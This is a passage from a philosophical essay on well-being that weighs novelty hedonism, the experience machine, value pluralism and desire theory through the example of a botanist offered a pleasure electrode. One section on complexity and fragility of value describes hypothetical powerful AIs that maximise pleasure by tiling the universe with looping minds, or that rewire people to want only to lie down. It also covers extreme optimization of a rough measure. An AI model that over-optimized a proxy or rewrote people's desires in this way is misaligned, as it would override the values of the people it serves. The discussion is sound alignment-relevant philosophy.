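Bramble recognizes that his view may seem wrong to someone who enjoys her coffee every morning, or who stops for the hundredth time to smell a gardenia. He replies that many apparent repetitions include something new, such as a different conversation over the coffee, and that even exact repetitions can refresh people and keep them going until the next new pleasure. He also considers whether variety matters only because people tire of things, as they would if they listened to nothing but the Beatles. He grants that this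 is one reason for variety, but suspects that people tire of things partly because they sense how little new pleasure is left in them. He calls this speculation, and there are simpler explanations, such as Ng's evolutionary account of why the pleasure of eating fades, which doesn't assume that people sense the value of the next mouthful.

Whether Bramble's view is still hedonism depends on whether hedonists can count more than how good a life feels. He does count only feelings, since two people who have exactly the same pleasures and pains over their lives come out equally well off, whatever happens outside their minds. But he also counts whether a pleasure is new. If two people drink the same coffee with the same enjoyment, one for the first time and the other for the thousandth, only the first gains by it. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble tries to make this less strange by evaluating whole lives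 instead of moments. He asks whether a life contained a certain kind of feeling, and gives no single instance a value of its own. A critic can still object that novelty has become a second value alongside pleasure.

The same reasoning applies to pain, and Bramble accepts that a purely repeated pain does no harm in itself. His examples include giving blood, teeth cleaning, and air turbulence, which no longer bothers him after hundreds of flights. He thinks people stop minding such pains because they realise, at some level, that the pains have stopped making their lives worse. Repeated pain can still do harm by spoiling other pleasures or causing despair, so there can be good reason to relieve it. He suspects that the suffering of animals in factory farms changes and gets worse over time, in which case it would not be pure repetition.

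These examples of routine pain are mild, which makes the claim look more plausible than it is. A patient might have the same hour of agony every night and forget it by morning, so that no dread or despair builds up. On Bramble's view, a doctor who prevented every attack after the first would not spare her anything bad in itself. Pearce, whose main aim is to abolish suffering, could hardly accept that.

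Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, turn the problem into a dilemma. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, the theory treats pleasure and pain differently, which they find deeply implausible. If neither counts, eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than eternal suffering. Suppose two immortals have each felt every kind of pleasure and pain they are capable of, at full strength. From then on, one enjoys herself for ever and the other suffers for ever. Neither feels anything new, so on this view their lives are equally good. Timmerman and Pereira think Bramble can avoid the dilemma only by letting repetitions count, but he would then lose his main defence against the conclusion that enough years in the pigsty make Porky's life better than a normal one.

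Bramble's view also gives little support to *lasting* bliss. A hedonist who accepted it would prefer a varied life to the electrode, but once she had felt a pleasure at full strength, she would have no reason to prolong it except for its effects.

### If variety is only a means

Suppose variety matters only because it keeps people alive and their pleasures fresh. Suppose also that the surgeon can hold the botanist at a steady 25, and that the nurse takes care of everything else. If the botanist would average 18 on the raised scale, the steady life gives her 7 more points per waking hour, and the gradations no longer serve a purpose. A hedonist who adds up felt value has to recommend the steady life.

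Pearce comes close to conceding this. He writes that uniform well-being would mean giving up the signalling role of feelings, perhaps by handing everything over to AI that feels nothing. He calls this an option for the future, though "more radical than the hedonic uplift I explore". In the same series of posts, he says part of him longs for an ecstatic form of epilepsy, and he asks a dozen AI systems how to grow nerve clusters for "perpetual ecstatic experience". None of this suggests he thinks the dips are good in themselves.

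He can still argue from caution. At a constant 25, the botanist would not feel any worse if the nurse stopped coming, and she could never learn from experience that a state worth 30 existed. With gradations, she would feel the danger and could recognise the better state. That is a good reason to keep gradations as long as nobody knows which states are best or whether people can safely leave everything to machines. But the reason gets weaker as the machines improve, and it would disappear if they could both protect her and search for better states.

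A hedonist might also point out that experiences can vary while the level of pleasure stays the same. A symphony moves its listeners partly through tension and release, and no single moment of it feels like hearing the whole. If the best experiences are like this, as Crisp's choice between Haydn and the oyster suggests, a life at a steady 25 would still have to contain many different things. Link and Leona could stay at 25 all day and still have their mornings, afternoons and nights. This would preserve variety in what people experience, but not Pearce's gradations in how good it feels. The argument also assumes that no simple, static state feels better than any symphony. If one did, a hedonist would have to choose it.

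Bramble's answer doesn't depend on this, because he denies that a second identical year at 25 adds anything in itself. But his answer commits him to saying the same about a second identical year of agony. Other hedonists may accept the steady life as the ideal and regard a varied, happy one as the best anyone can manage for now. Anyone who thinks the botanist would be missing something even at a steady 25, with her safety assured and no better feeling available, is judging her life by more than felt value, and some who think so would even want her to keep the capacity for boredom.

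## The case for many values

Anyone who thinks the botanist would be missing something at a steady 25 has to say what it is. Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the experience machine, each based on something that pleasure can't replace.

### Nozick's three reasons

Nozick's first reason is that people want to do things, not just seem to do them. He thought people want the experience of some activities only because they first want to do the activity. The botanist looks forward to the feeling of finishing her book because she wants to finish it. Nozick also asked why anyone should want to do an activity rather than merely experience it, but he left the question open.

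People also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick called someone who has spent years in the tank "an indeterminate blob". He thought there was no answer to whether she is brave, kind or witty, and concluded that plugging in is "a kind of suicide". This seems hasty, because a brave woman is still brave when she is asleep, and if the machine simulated a fire, she would presumably respond to it in her own way. His objection applies better to the surgeon's electrode, because someone who cares only about the current has little character left.

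Nozick's last reason for not plugging into the experience machine is that it cuts its user off from any deeper reality. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs. Some regard them as small experience machines, and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

Nozick then imagined two devices to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn its user into any sort of person she liked, and a result machine would produce any result she could have produced herself. The botanist could use one to become patient and brave and the other to put her finished book on the shelves, and then climb into the tank. Nozick was sure that nobody would become the person they wished to be and then plug in. He was most disturbed that the machines would live people's lives for them. Perhaps, he suggested, people want to live their own lives, actively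 and in contact with reality. That would reduce his three reasons to something close to one, so his argument supports at least one value besides pleasure, but not necessarily many.

In 1989 Nozick added an example that doesn't involve a machine. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds out that his friends and the critics snicker at his work, his partner is having affairs and his children detest him. Nozick thought few parents would wish such a life on a child. The man enjoys his marriage because he believes his partner is faithful, and he wants a faithful partner, not just the pleasure of believing he has one. It is hard to picture this life without picturing him learning the truth, so some of the horror may come from imagining a discovery that the example rules out.

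Nozick also compared two lives with the same total happiness, one getting steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. He thought most people would prefer the first and would even give up some happiness to have it. This is a problem for hedonists who simply add up felt value. But an experience machine could provide a life that keeps getting happier, so the preference is not a reason to refuse the machine.

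These arguments are compatible with using the experience machine briefly. Nozick accepted that it might teach people things and that its pleasures could be fine in limited doses. He probably wouldn't have objected to Smart's office worker, who uses his electrodes for a few hours in the evening.

### A real discovery and someone to enjoy it

Yudkowsky turned down Stock's pill even though he granted that it might be more fun than science. But he doesn't value discoveries on their own either. In Read the Sequences, he imagines a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them, and finds that he doesn't value them. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences. Yet experiences aren't enough for him, since he would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless characters in a simulation, even if they never learned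 the truth. He concludes that full value requires both a real discovery and someone who takes joy in it.

This differs from listing discovery and joy as separate goods. Let *h* be the felt value of the joy, and let *d* measure how much someone has really discovered. The table compares four simple ways of scoring the result. The numbers are arbitrary, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

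| Rule | Enjoyed discovery (*h* = 10, *d* = 2) | Pill (*h* = 10, *d* = 0) | Unenjoyed discovery (*h* = 0, *d* = 2) | Stronger pill (*h* = 40, *d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: *h* | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Separate goods: *h* + *d* | 12 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Strict joint rule: *h* × *d* | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose joint rule: *h* + *h* × *d* | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If pleasure and discovery are separate goods, a discovery that nobody enjoys still has some value, and a pill that gives enough pleasure makes up for having discovered nothing. Under the strict joint rule, which works like Mill's measure in Smart's algebra, the pill has no value, however good it feels. Under the loose rule, the pill has some value, but the same joy is worth more when it comes from a real discovery.

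Yudkowsky's wording fits the loose rule better, because he says only that *full* value needs both parts, and he values being free of a headache for its own sake. But under the loose rule, the stronger pill scores 40 and the enjoyed discovery scores 30. Someone who wants to refuse the pill no matter how good it gets needs the strict rule or a different kind of reason.

He also cares about how people reach an outcome. If two groups end up equally happy and well informed, he thinks it matters whether they got there by their own efforts or because someone secretly arranged their lives. Nozick likewise thought that people want to actually choose freely, not just seem to.

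### Complex and fragile values

The more such conditions there are, the harder it is to write down what people value. *Complexity of value* is the idea that no simple goal captures it. According to an entry on the idea, any simple goal proposed as all an AI needs is almost certainly wrong.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrate the problem with a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one moral theory to the letter throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. A powerful machine told to satisfy human desires might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which would amount to Forrester's desire machine for the whole species. Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of worlds that maximise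 pleasure as a sign that people value other things too. That is reasonable, although some of the dislike may be horror at what would happen to everyone now alive.

In *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that human value has several dimensions, and that some are so important that losing just one of them would leave the future worth almost nothing. For example, a civilisation might share every human value except boredom. Its people would care about beauty, love and understanding, and would search for the best experience these can provide. Once they found it, they would replay it for ever, and nobody would complain, because only boredom would give them a reason to stop.

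A hedonist who adds up felt value sees nothing wrong with this civilisation, because it found the best experience and kept it. Yudkowsky thinks intelligent beings would not necessarily get bored and look for something new. His *In Praise of Boredom* explains that an efficient searcher explores only while it expects to find something sufficiently better, and then repeats the best option it has found. Boredom may have evolved because it made animals explore, but humans now want novelty for its own sake.

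People don't want novelty in everything. Nobody should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. But playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever ought to be boring, and changing the shade of the pixels each time would not help. Yudkowsky suggests that an activity is new, roughly, if it can still teach someone something. Readers objected that plenty of people are happy to go bowling or play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, and asked whether he was describing human boredom or his own. Even bowlers might not want to repeat one identical game forever, but their contentment suggests people need less novelty than he thinks.

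Yudkowsky's other two examples each lack one part of the joint requirement. One mind seeks the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it has discovered or loved anything, and so becomes its own experience machine. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious and so can't enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. They think individual lives can be similar. Someone in chronic pain may have a life closer to the average than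 to the best, even if she has good friends, plenty of money and otherwise good health.

In this model, losing one good completely reduces the total to zero because the goods are multiplied together. If someone adds five equally important goods instead, losing one completely removes a fifth of the total. Fragility in this model is therefore the strict joint rule applied to more than two things. Anyone who rejects that rule can accept that there are many values without thinking that losing one would ruin everything.

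Katja Grace (2022) raises a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples remove a value altogether, which shows little about small errors. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by someone trying to write down human values from memory. She finds it hard to describe a small difference that would be a disaster, and asks whether it would be a catastrophe to value satisfaction slightly more, relative to joy, than one should.

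If total value is the product of five factors, setting one to zero reduces the total to zero, but cutting all five by 1 per cent reduces it by only about 5 per cent. So value could be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and still survive small errors.

Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, agrees with Grace that the examples involve rather specific changes. Yudkowsky sometimes goes further, as when he writes that mutating an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the result fall off rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen concerns extreme optimization of a rough measure. Two measures may agree about ordinary options but disagree wildly about the options that score highest on one of them, so a powerful enough search for the highest score on one can find an option that is no better than random on the other.

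In ordinary life, pleasure is a fair guide to whether someone has friends, health and interesting work. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that hedonists and pluralists give similar advice about how to help people today, because money, education and health serve both pleasure and the other goods. The electrode is a small example of the two standards diverging, since it offers the most pleasure and none of the other goods. But one case where the difference matters doesn't show that every difference does. Carlsmith says the general argument is not airtight and needs a better account of when and why the two standards diverge.

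Carlsmith also reports that some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences on a machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideals would destroy nearly all value. Yudkowsky might reply that they would change their minds after enough thought, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient prediction that nobody has yet defended. The boredom case is therefore a good test of whether someone values novelty for its own sake, but it gives people who don't value it no reason to start.

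### When values compete

When an agent has many values, they conflict. Suppose the botanist's rarest moss produces its spores only during the week of her friend's wedding abroad. She goes to the wedding, and is right to, but she is sorry to have missed the spores.

Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams thought this kind of regret supports pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that they and others argued that someone can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up. This would be odd if all her options offered different amounts of the same thing. Nobody who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note regrets not taking the £10. But if knowledge and friendship are different goods, going to the wedding doesn't give her the knowledge she would have gained from the moss.

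Hedonists can explain the regret differently. Pleasures differ in how they feel even if they are all good for the same reason, so she may miss the particular thrill of the moss. Or the regret may be left over from a useful habit of noticing lost opportunities. The pluralist's explanation better fits what she would say, that she wanted to see the moss. But people can be wrong about why things matter, so the argument from regret gives pluralism only modest support.

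The philosopher Ruth Chang finds it hard to believe that a friendship and a scientific theory are valuable only because each has some amount of the same thing, as theories with only one basic value imply. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, pluralism became the dominant view among value theorists only fairly recently. It seems truer to the variety of valuable things, but pluralists have difficulty explaining how to compare them.

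Some comparisons seem to have no answer. Say the botanist can't decide whether an evening with her friend would be better than an evening with her book. If the two were exactly equal, adding a slightly better dinner to one of them should settle it, but she may find that it doesn't. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang proposes instead that they are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

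Incomparability is a problem for anyone who wants to refuse the electrode. If nobody can compare its pleasure with the botanist's friendship and work, then having the operation is not worse than refusing it, and she makes no mistake by accepting. The pluralist therefore needs some comparisons across kinds of value to be possible, and Chang argues that some are. People who can't rank Mozart against Michelangelo can still rank Mozart above a hopeless painter, so the difference between music and painting doesn't prevent every comparison. Similarly, a lifelong friendship is clearly worth more than a pleasant sneeze. But the surgeon is offering an enormous pleasure, which is much harder to compare with friendship and work.

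Deliberation is still useful despite these difficulties. The botanist, for example, can rule out many bad ways to spend the week. Weinstock (1998) writes in *Moral pluralism* that pluralism may imply real moral dilemmas, but that they don't seriously threaten practical reason.

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern pluralist, thought that people's ultimate ends can conflict and that no perfect society could combine them all. In his view, this conflict is why the freedom to choose matters so much. If people's ends never conflicted, the agony of choosing would disappear, and the freedom to choose would lose its central importance.

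Suppose, though, that the botanist could be in two places during that week. She could see the spores and dance at the wedding, and it is hard to believe she would turn this down to keep her dilemma. A pluralist who values both events should be glad not to have to choose between them. Nozick's wish to choose freely doesn't change this, because people can choose freely between two pleasant walks without any clash of values.

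Competition mostly seems to be a drawback of having many values, though it may occasionally be part of one of them. If her friend fell ill and she gave up the week to sit by the bed, the sacrifice would be part of what made her visit an act of devotion. But she wouldn't arrange for rare mosses to ripen at awkward times so that she could show more devotion. The electrode removes the conflict by making her stop caring about both the moss and the friend. A pluralist can object to that loss without valuing the competition.

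### The hedonist's replies

Hedonists, who need only one value, first object that the pluralist's list of values is arbitrary. They ask why it should include knowledge and friendship but not, say, neatness or being tall. A pluralist can answer any counterexample by adding an item, and has no obvious way to tell when the list is complete. Crisp's doubts about the evolutionary origins of people's respect for achievement also apply to most items on the list, and Yudkowsky himself calls the human form of boredom "a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us".

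But a list with one item can be arbitrary too. A hedonist who is asked why pleasure is good will point to what it is like, and a pluralist can say something similar about understanding or love. Pleasure also has an evolutionary history, as Crisp allows. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two theories that explain the same judgements equally well, but this dispute is partly about which judgements a theory has to explain. Nozick also suggests a connection between the items on the list. He thought people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". It makes sense to be glad about a friendship or a discovery, and less sense to be glad about being tall. This doesn't settle exactly what belongs on the list, so part of the complaint stands.

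Yudkowsky instead answers that his values are human ones, and that he cares about them even though he doesn't claim every possible mind would share them. This makes the charge of arbitrariness less damaging, but gives him less to say to Carlsmith's friends. Nozick can tell them that they are missing something important whether they want it or not, while Yudkowsky can mainly say that he would hate to live in the world they prefer.

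A second reply is that everything on the list usually brings pleasure. People enjoy their friends, take pride in their work and like finding things out. When a friendship brings nothing but misery for years, most people stop thinking it is good for them. The simplest explanation is that pleasure is what makes these things valuable.

Yudkowsky answers that an action can have several results that matter. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he values the relief both for itself and because it helps him write. For hedonism to be true, happiness would have to be the *only* result that mattered, not just the most important result of every choice. We can't test this in ordinary life, where pleasure and the other goods arrive together, so the fact that friendship is usually pleasant doesn't help decide the matter. The cases of the pill and the deceived husband separate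 pleasure from the other goods, and if people still care whether they have those goods, pleasure was not all they cared about. Their reactions could be mistaken, though, and surveys have since found that reactions to such cases depend on the details.

The hedonist's strongest reply is that a life with every other good and no enjoyment seems empty. In Crisp's example, Q gets all of P's pleasure from the machine without any of P's achievements, while R achieves everything P does but enjoys none of it. Many people who think Q is missing something would still much rather be Q than R. If pleasure is worth a good deal on its own and the other goods are worth so little without it, pleasure does not look like just one value among others.

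A pluralist who treats the goods as separate might insist that R's life has some value. Nozick's account of feeling makes this a little easier to believe. He thought people want to be moved by tragedy and to feel profound connections with others, and that these experiences are very different from happiness. R might have such experiences even if he is never cheerful. But if R feels nothing good, it is hard to see how he benefits from his achievements.

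Someone who holds the joint view can agree with the hedonist about R, because both joint rules give a discovery that nobody enjoys a score of zero. Only the loose rule also explains why Q's life is worth having. It gives P a score of 30, Q a score of 10 and R a score of zero, so it fits the hedonist's best example and still counts the difference between P and Q.

The loose rule, however, no longer guarantees that the botanist will refuse the electrode. It sets no limit on the value of pleasure, so the pleasure from a strong enough current will outweigh her friendship, her book and all the pleasure she takes in them. She could avoid this by putting a ceiling on how much pleasure alone can be worth, but she would have to explain where the ceiling is and why. Without a ceiling, if she wants to refuse however good the electrode feels, she needs a reason other than the total value, such as the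 fact that she cares about her friend now and the operation would stop her caring.

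## The case for keeping what one already wants

The botanist's care for her friend gives her a reason to refuse the electrode, however good the current feels. Desire theory builds such reasons into its account of her well-being. Most of what she wants is not a feeling. She wants an accurate book on mosses, a lasting friendship and a species named after her old teacher, and the current provides none of these. It either leaves these desires unsatisfied or removes them.

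If the current stops her wanting to finish the book, desire theorists lose part of their objection, because the abandoned manuscript no longer frustrates any desire she has. Some of them hold that getting something benefits her only if she wants it at the time. They can still point to the satisfactions she would have had as a botanist, but a strong enough desire for the current might outweigh those. The defence works best against the experience machine, which leaves her old desires in place.

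### Wanting something and wanting to believe it

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguished two theories. Preference-Hedonism counts only a person's preferences about what she can notice in her own mind, while the Success Theory counts all her preferences about her own life. The Success Theory implies that his partner's affairs are bad for Nozick's deceived husband, while Preference-Hedonism implies that they aren't, because he believes he has the faithful partner he wants.

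In one of Parfit's examples, a parent tries to give his children a good start, then goes into exile and never hears of them again. The education he chose leaves one child unemployable, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. He wanted to be a successful parent and failed, so on the Success Theory his life has gone worse, though he will never know it. Parfit thought a Success Theorist should say the same if the children's lives went badly only after the parent's death, because death would only ensure that he never found out, and exile already ensures that.

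The same distinction explains why someone might refuse a comforting belief. Suppose the botanist's friend falls ill, and a doctor offers the botanist a pill that will make her certain the friend has recovered. She can predict that the friend will be just as ill after she swallows it, so the pill would do nothing to satisfy her desire for the friend to recover. She can act only on her beliefs, but that doesn't make them what she wants. Similarly, a driver relies on a map to reach a town, but redrawing the map would not bring the town closer. The botanist may also want peace of mind, which the pill would give her, but that is a separate desire.

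Desire theorists also have to limit which desires count. Parfit imagined sympathizing with a stranger who has a disease that people think is fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better, so the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. By this standard, the botanist's wish to be a good friend counts, but her wish for her friend's good health may not. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks the restriction excludes too much, because a fan who strongly wants her team to win does seem to benefit when it wins. On either view, the botanist's desires for the book and the friendship still count, and the electrode doesn't satisfy them.

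### An addictive drug

The problem arises when someone adds a new desire instead of frustrating an old one. Parfit imagined injecting a person with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. She would be in great pain if she had to wait more than an hour, but she has ample supplies and never has to wait. Otherwise her days go on as before.

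Suppose a desire theorist adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones. If an addict satisfies a desire of strength 8 for her drug each morning, but also has a frustrated wish of strength 3 not to be an addict, she gains 5 points a day. Over forty years, or 14,600 days, she gains 73,000 points from a drug that does nothing for her except satisfy the desire it creates. Parfit found it implausible that this benefits her at all.

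Parfit rejected the obvious repair, which is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. He pointed out that someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored the desire, it would imply that her agony could not be bad for her.

Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict would rather not be an addict, and she takes her morning cravings into account when she forms this preference, so the theory doesn't count them again. This gives the answer Parfit wanted. It also lets him prefer fifty superb years to an endless life barely worth living, even though the small satisfactions of the endless life would eventually add up to more.

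Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that anyone can define global preferences so that they include the desires that should count and exclude the addict's cravings. The wish to become a philosopher is among the largest desires a person can have, yet it isn't about a whole life. And the addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, so her craving for it seems to count too. Heathwood also criticizes the example of the fifty superb years. A life twice as long and 95 per cent as good each year seems better than the original, and a life twice as long as that, with another small drop in quality, seems better still. Each step multiplies the total by 1.9, and enough steps lead to the long, drab life. Anyone who prefers the longer life at every step but still prefers the first life to the last has inconsistent global preferences.

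Even if we can define global preferences, they provide only a limited case against the botanist's electrode. The addict regrets her addiction, but the surgeon has promised the botanist that she won't mind what she has lost. She might prefer her ordinary life while she is living it and the electrode once she has it. When someone would be glad of either choice, Parfit compared how glad they would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, staying at home gives him the better evening. By that test, a botanist who would be overjoyed with life on the electrode is better off having it. But if the current absorbs her so much that she never thinks about her life as a whole, she has no global preference for it, and the test favours her ordinary life. It would be strange for the verdict to depend on whether she briefly thought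 each day about how well her life was going.

### Acquiring the desire to plug in

Lowe and Stenberg argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory. They raise two objections. One is very similar to the familiar objection to hedonism, and the other concerns whether someone who accepts desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in.

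Desire theory implies that the minority who would like to plug in would be better off doing so, which invites an objection parallel to the familiar one against hedonism. If critics of hedonism are right that it is a mistake to say everyone would be better off plugged in, it seems odd that this should be true of the minority who want to. Bramble makes a similar point in an article on Nozick's machine. He writes that when people meet someone who would happily plug in, they tend to think this person is making a mistake, and not just about his own preferences. Bramble even doubts that he himself wants contact with reality for its own sake, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best.

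A desire theorist might reply that people imagine using the machine with their own desires, and then pity its willing users for losing what they themselves would miss. That may well explain many reactions, but not Bramble's if he is right about his own desires.

The question about forming a desire is harder, because it applies to people who do care about reality. Suppose the botanist doesn't want to plug in, but a pill would give her a desire to do so stronger than all her present desires combined, and she could satisfy it the same day. If more satisfaction is always better, her present reluctance seems to be only an obstacle. As with the addictive drug, someone who adds up satisfactions has to welcome a desire whose only merit is that it is strong and easy to satisfy.

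One response is to deny that creating a satisfied desire benefits anyone. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, calls this a preference-affecting view. Satisfying the preferences people already have is good, but giving them new preferences and satisfying those is neutral in itself. On this view, neither the addictive drug nor the pill does any good. Both may also do harm by leaving existing preferences unsatisfied, which no number of new satisfactions can make up for.

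The post applies this to an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happily married philosopher who loves mountain biking can take a pill that makes him want only to learn about the world. If he takes it, he will leave his wife, his friends and his work, live modestly and read all day, and he will be happier and more satisfied than before. He has no false beliefs about his situation. According to the post, if he prefers to keep his attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him, however much he enjoyed reading.

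This view protects the botanist, but it undervalues some ordinary gains. In an example of Heathwood's, someone has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. It is natural to say that he would benefit, and that a friend who talked him into trying it would be doing him a favour. But on a strict preference-affecting view, the new desire and its satisfaction add nothing in themselves. The post also considers a compromise, which lets new satisfactions outweigh old attachments only when the gain is large enough, but concludes that this still imposes too much on people. The compromise would also let the pleasure from a strong enough electrode outweigh the botanist's existing attachments.

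Heathwood gives a different reason for keeping one's attachments. He imagines a billionaire offering him a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to him now, along with a drug that will gradually make him want them all and stop missing his old life. He concludes that the new life would be better for him, because it would satisfy far more of the desires he would have in it, yet he would not even contemplate accepting. He doesn't think this refusal is irrational, though he leaves open what makes it rational. If he is right, the botanist can have good reason to keep what she wants even if the electrode would be better for her, but desire theory would no longer justify her refusal.

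### The desire machine

The drug and the pill each add one desire, but the surgery Forrester describes in *The Desire Machine* makes a person want everything that happens. If the botanist has this surgery, she will want her book to stay unfinished for as long as it does, and if her friend is ill, she will want the illness too.

A desire theorist can come to endorse this machine by small, sensible steps. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. The desire for woodworking seems better to acquire because it is much easier to satisfy. If desires that are easy to satisfy are better to acquire, then desires that the world already satisfies are best. This reasoning depends on judging the change by the desires a person has afterwards. Judging it by her earlier desires would rule out the machine, but would also imply that outgrowing almost any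 childhood ambition is a mistake.

Some desire theorists would rule out the machine by requiring that any change to a person's desires make them more coherent. Desires are incoherent when, for instance, someone wants two contradictory things, wants an end but not the means to it, or has a desire they want not to have. On this proposal, people may revise their desires little by little until the whole set fits together, as they revise their beliefs. The desires the machine produces may fit together perfectly, but they are not a coherent development of the botanist's earlier desires, so the botanist should refuse.

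Forrester objects that people revise their beliefs in response to observations, which keep those beliefs tied to the world, whereas nothing obvious plays this role for desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has suggested using people's judgements of lives they have lived, but anyone who had lived on the desire machine would judge that life very favourably.

Coherence is also a poor guide to which changes in desire are appropriate. Forrester's present desires are hardly a more coherent version of those he had at five, yet there was nothing wrong with the change. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. A defender of coherence could reply that a child becomes an adult through thousands of small changes, each coherent enough. But a slower machine that altered one desire a week might also pass that test.

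The last and most damaging objection is that coherence can give the botanist a reason not to enter the machine, but doesn't imply that life on it is bad for her. Someone who had been on the machine since birth would never have undergone an incoherent change, and she would have more satisfied desires than anyone else. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, her life would be better than anyone else's.

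Forrester therefore changes the account of well-being itself. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and admiration is fitting when its object is admirable. On his view, a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is worth wanting. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's well-being. If we include the strength of desires, as desire theorists usually do, her well-being is

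*W* = Σ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of each satisfied desire and *f*ᵢ is how fitting it is. The botanist on the machine wants every injustice in the world, as well as her own idleness. Forrester thinks it is clear that such desires weigh so little that the total falls.

This is less clear than Forrester suggests, because the machine produces so many desires. Suppose the botanist has forty satisfied desires, each with a strength of 1 and a fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 32. A thousand new desires of the same strength with a fittingness of 0.02 add only 20, but ten thousand add 200. Forrester allows that satisfying even an unfitting desire may add something, and if so, enough of them will always outweigh the fitting ones. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, describes a version in which some objects have negative weights, so that getting them makes a life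 worse. That would stop satisfied desires for injustices from adding to her total. But many good things also happen, such as strangers recovering from illness. It is fitting to want these, and the botanist on the machine wants all of them. Forrester could reply by adding Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life, since very little of value happens in hers.

The drawback of this solution is that well-being no longer depends on desires alone, because something other than the botanist's desires determines which of them are worth satisfying. Forrester calls this only a partial departure, because what is worth wanting can vary from one individual to another. It is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. Even so, many people are attracted to desire theory because it lets them reject other people's opinions about what they ought to want, and under this version those opinions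 could matter again.

It also doesn't settle what to do about the surgeon's electrode. A hedonist can use the same formula and insist that only pleasure is worth wanting, which would make the botanist's desire for the current entirely fitting. A pluralist will give more weight to her desires for friendship and knowledge. Parfit ended his essay by tentatively suggesting a similar combination. The good life might consist in having knowledge, love, rational activity and an awareness of beauty, and strongly wanting them, and neither half may have much value without the other. On that view, the botanist under the current has only the strong desire, and it is for the wrong thing.

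A desire theorist can refuse to add any such standard, but he then has to accept some strange lives as good. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in useful mathematics but, even knowing all the facts, would rather spend his life counting blades of grass. On a pure desire theory, counting grass may be best for him. Some people will accept this, since he harms nobody and is doing what he wants. But then they can hardly object to a woman who knows all the facts and wants only the electrical current that gives her pleasure.

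### If pleasure consists in desire

Heathwood thinks the best version of hedonism and the best version of desire theory are the same theory. He holds that a person is pleased about something if and only if, at that moment, she wants it for its own sake and believes she has it.

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, thinks, like Crisp, that sensations as different as the taste of beer and the warmth of the sun are pleasures because the person wants them. He adds that she must want to be feeling them for their own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting a pleasure.

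An obvious objection is that people often get what they wanted and don't enjoy it. Heathwood once craved a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but hated it when he ate it. He explains that the desire vanished as soon as he tasted the cereal, so he never had the taste and the desire at the same time. In the opposite case, his wife surprised him with a shoulder massage while he was working, and he wanted it as soon as it began, though he hadn't beforehand.

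If this account is right, stimulation can't give the botanist pleasure without satisfying one of her desires. While the current is on, she always wants the sensation she is having, and the greater the pleasure, the stronger that desire. The electrode may leave her older desires unsatisfied, but it continuously satisfies this new one. If well-being is the sum of such satisfactions, a pleasant enough current makes her very well off.

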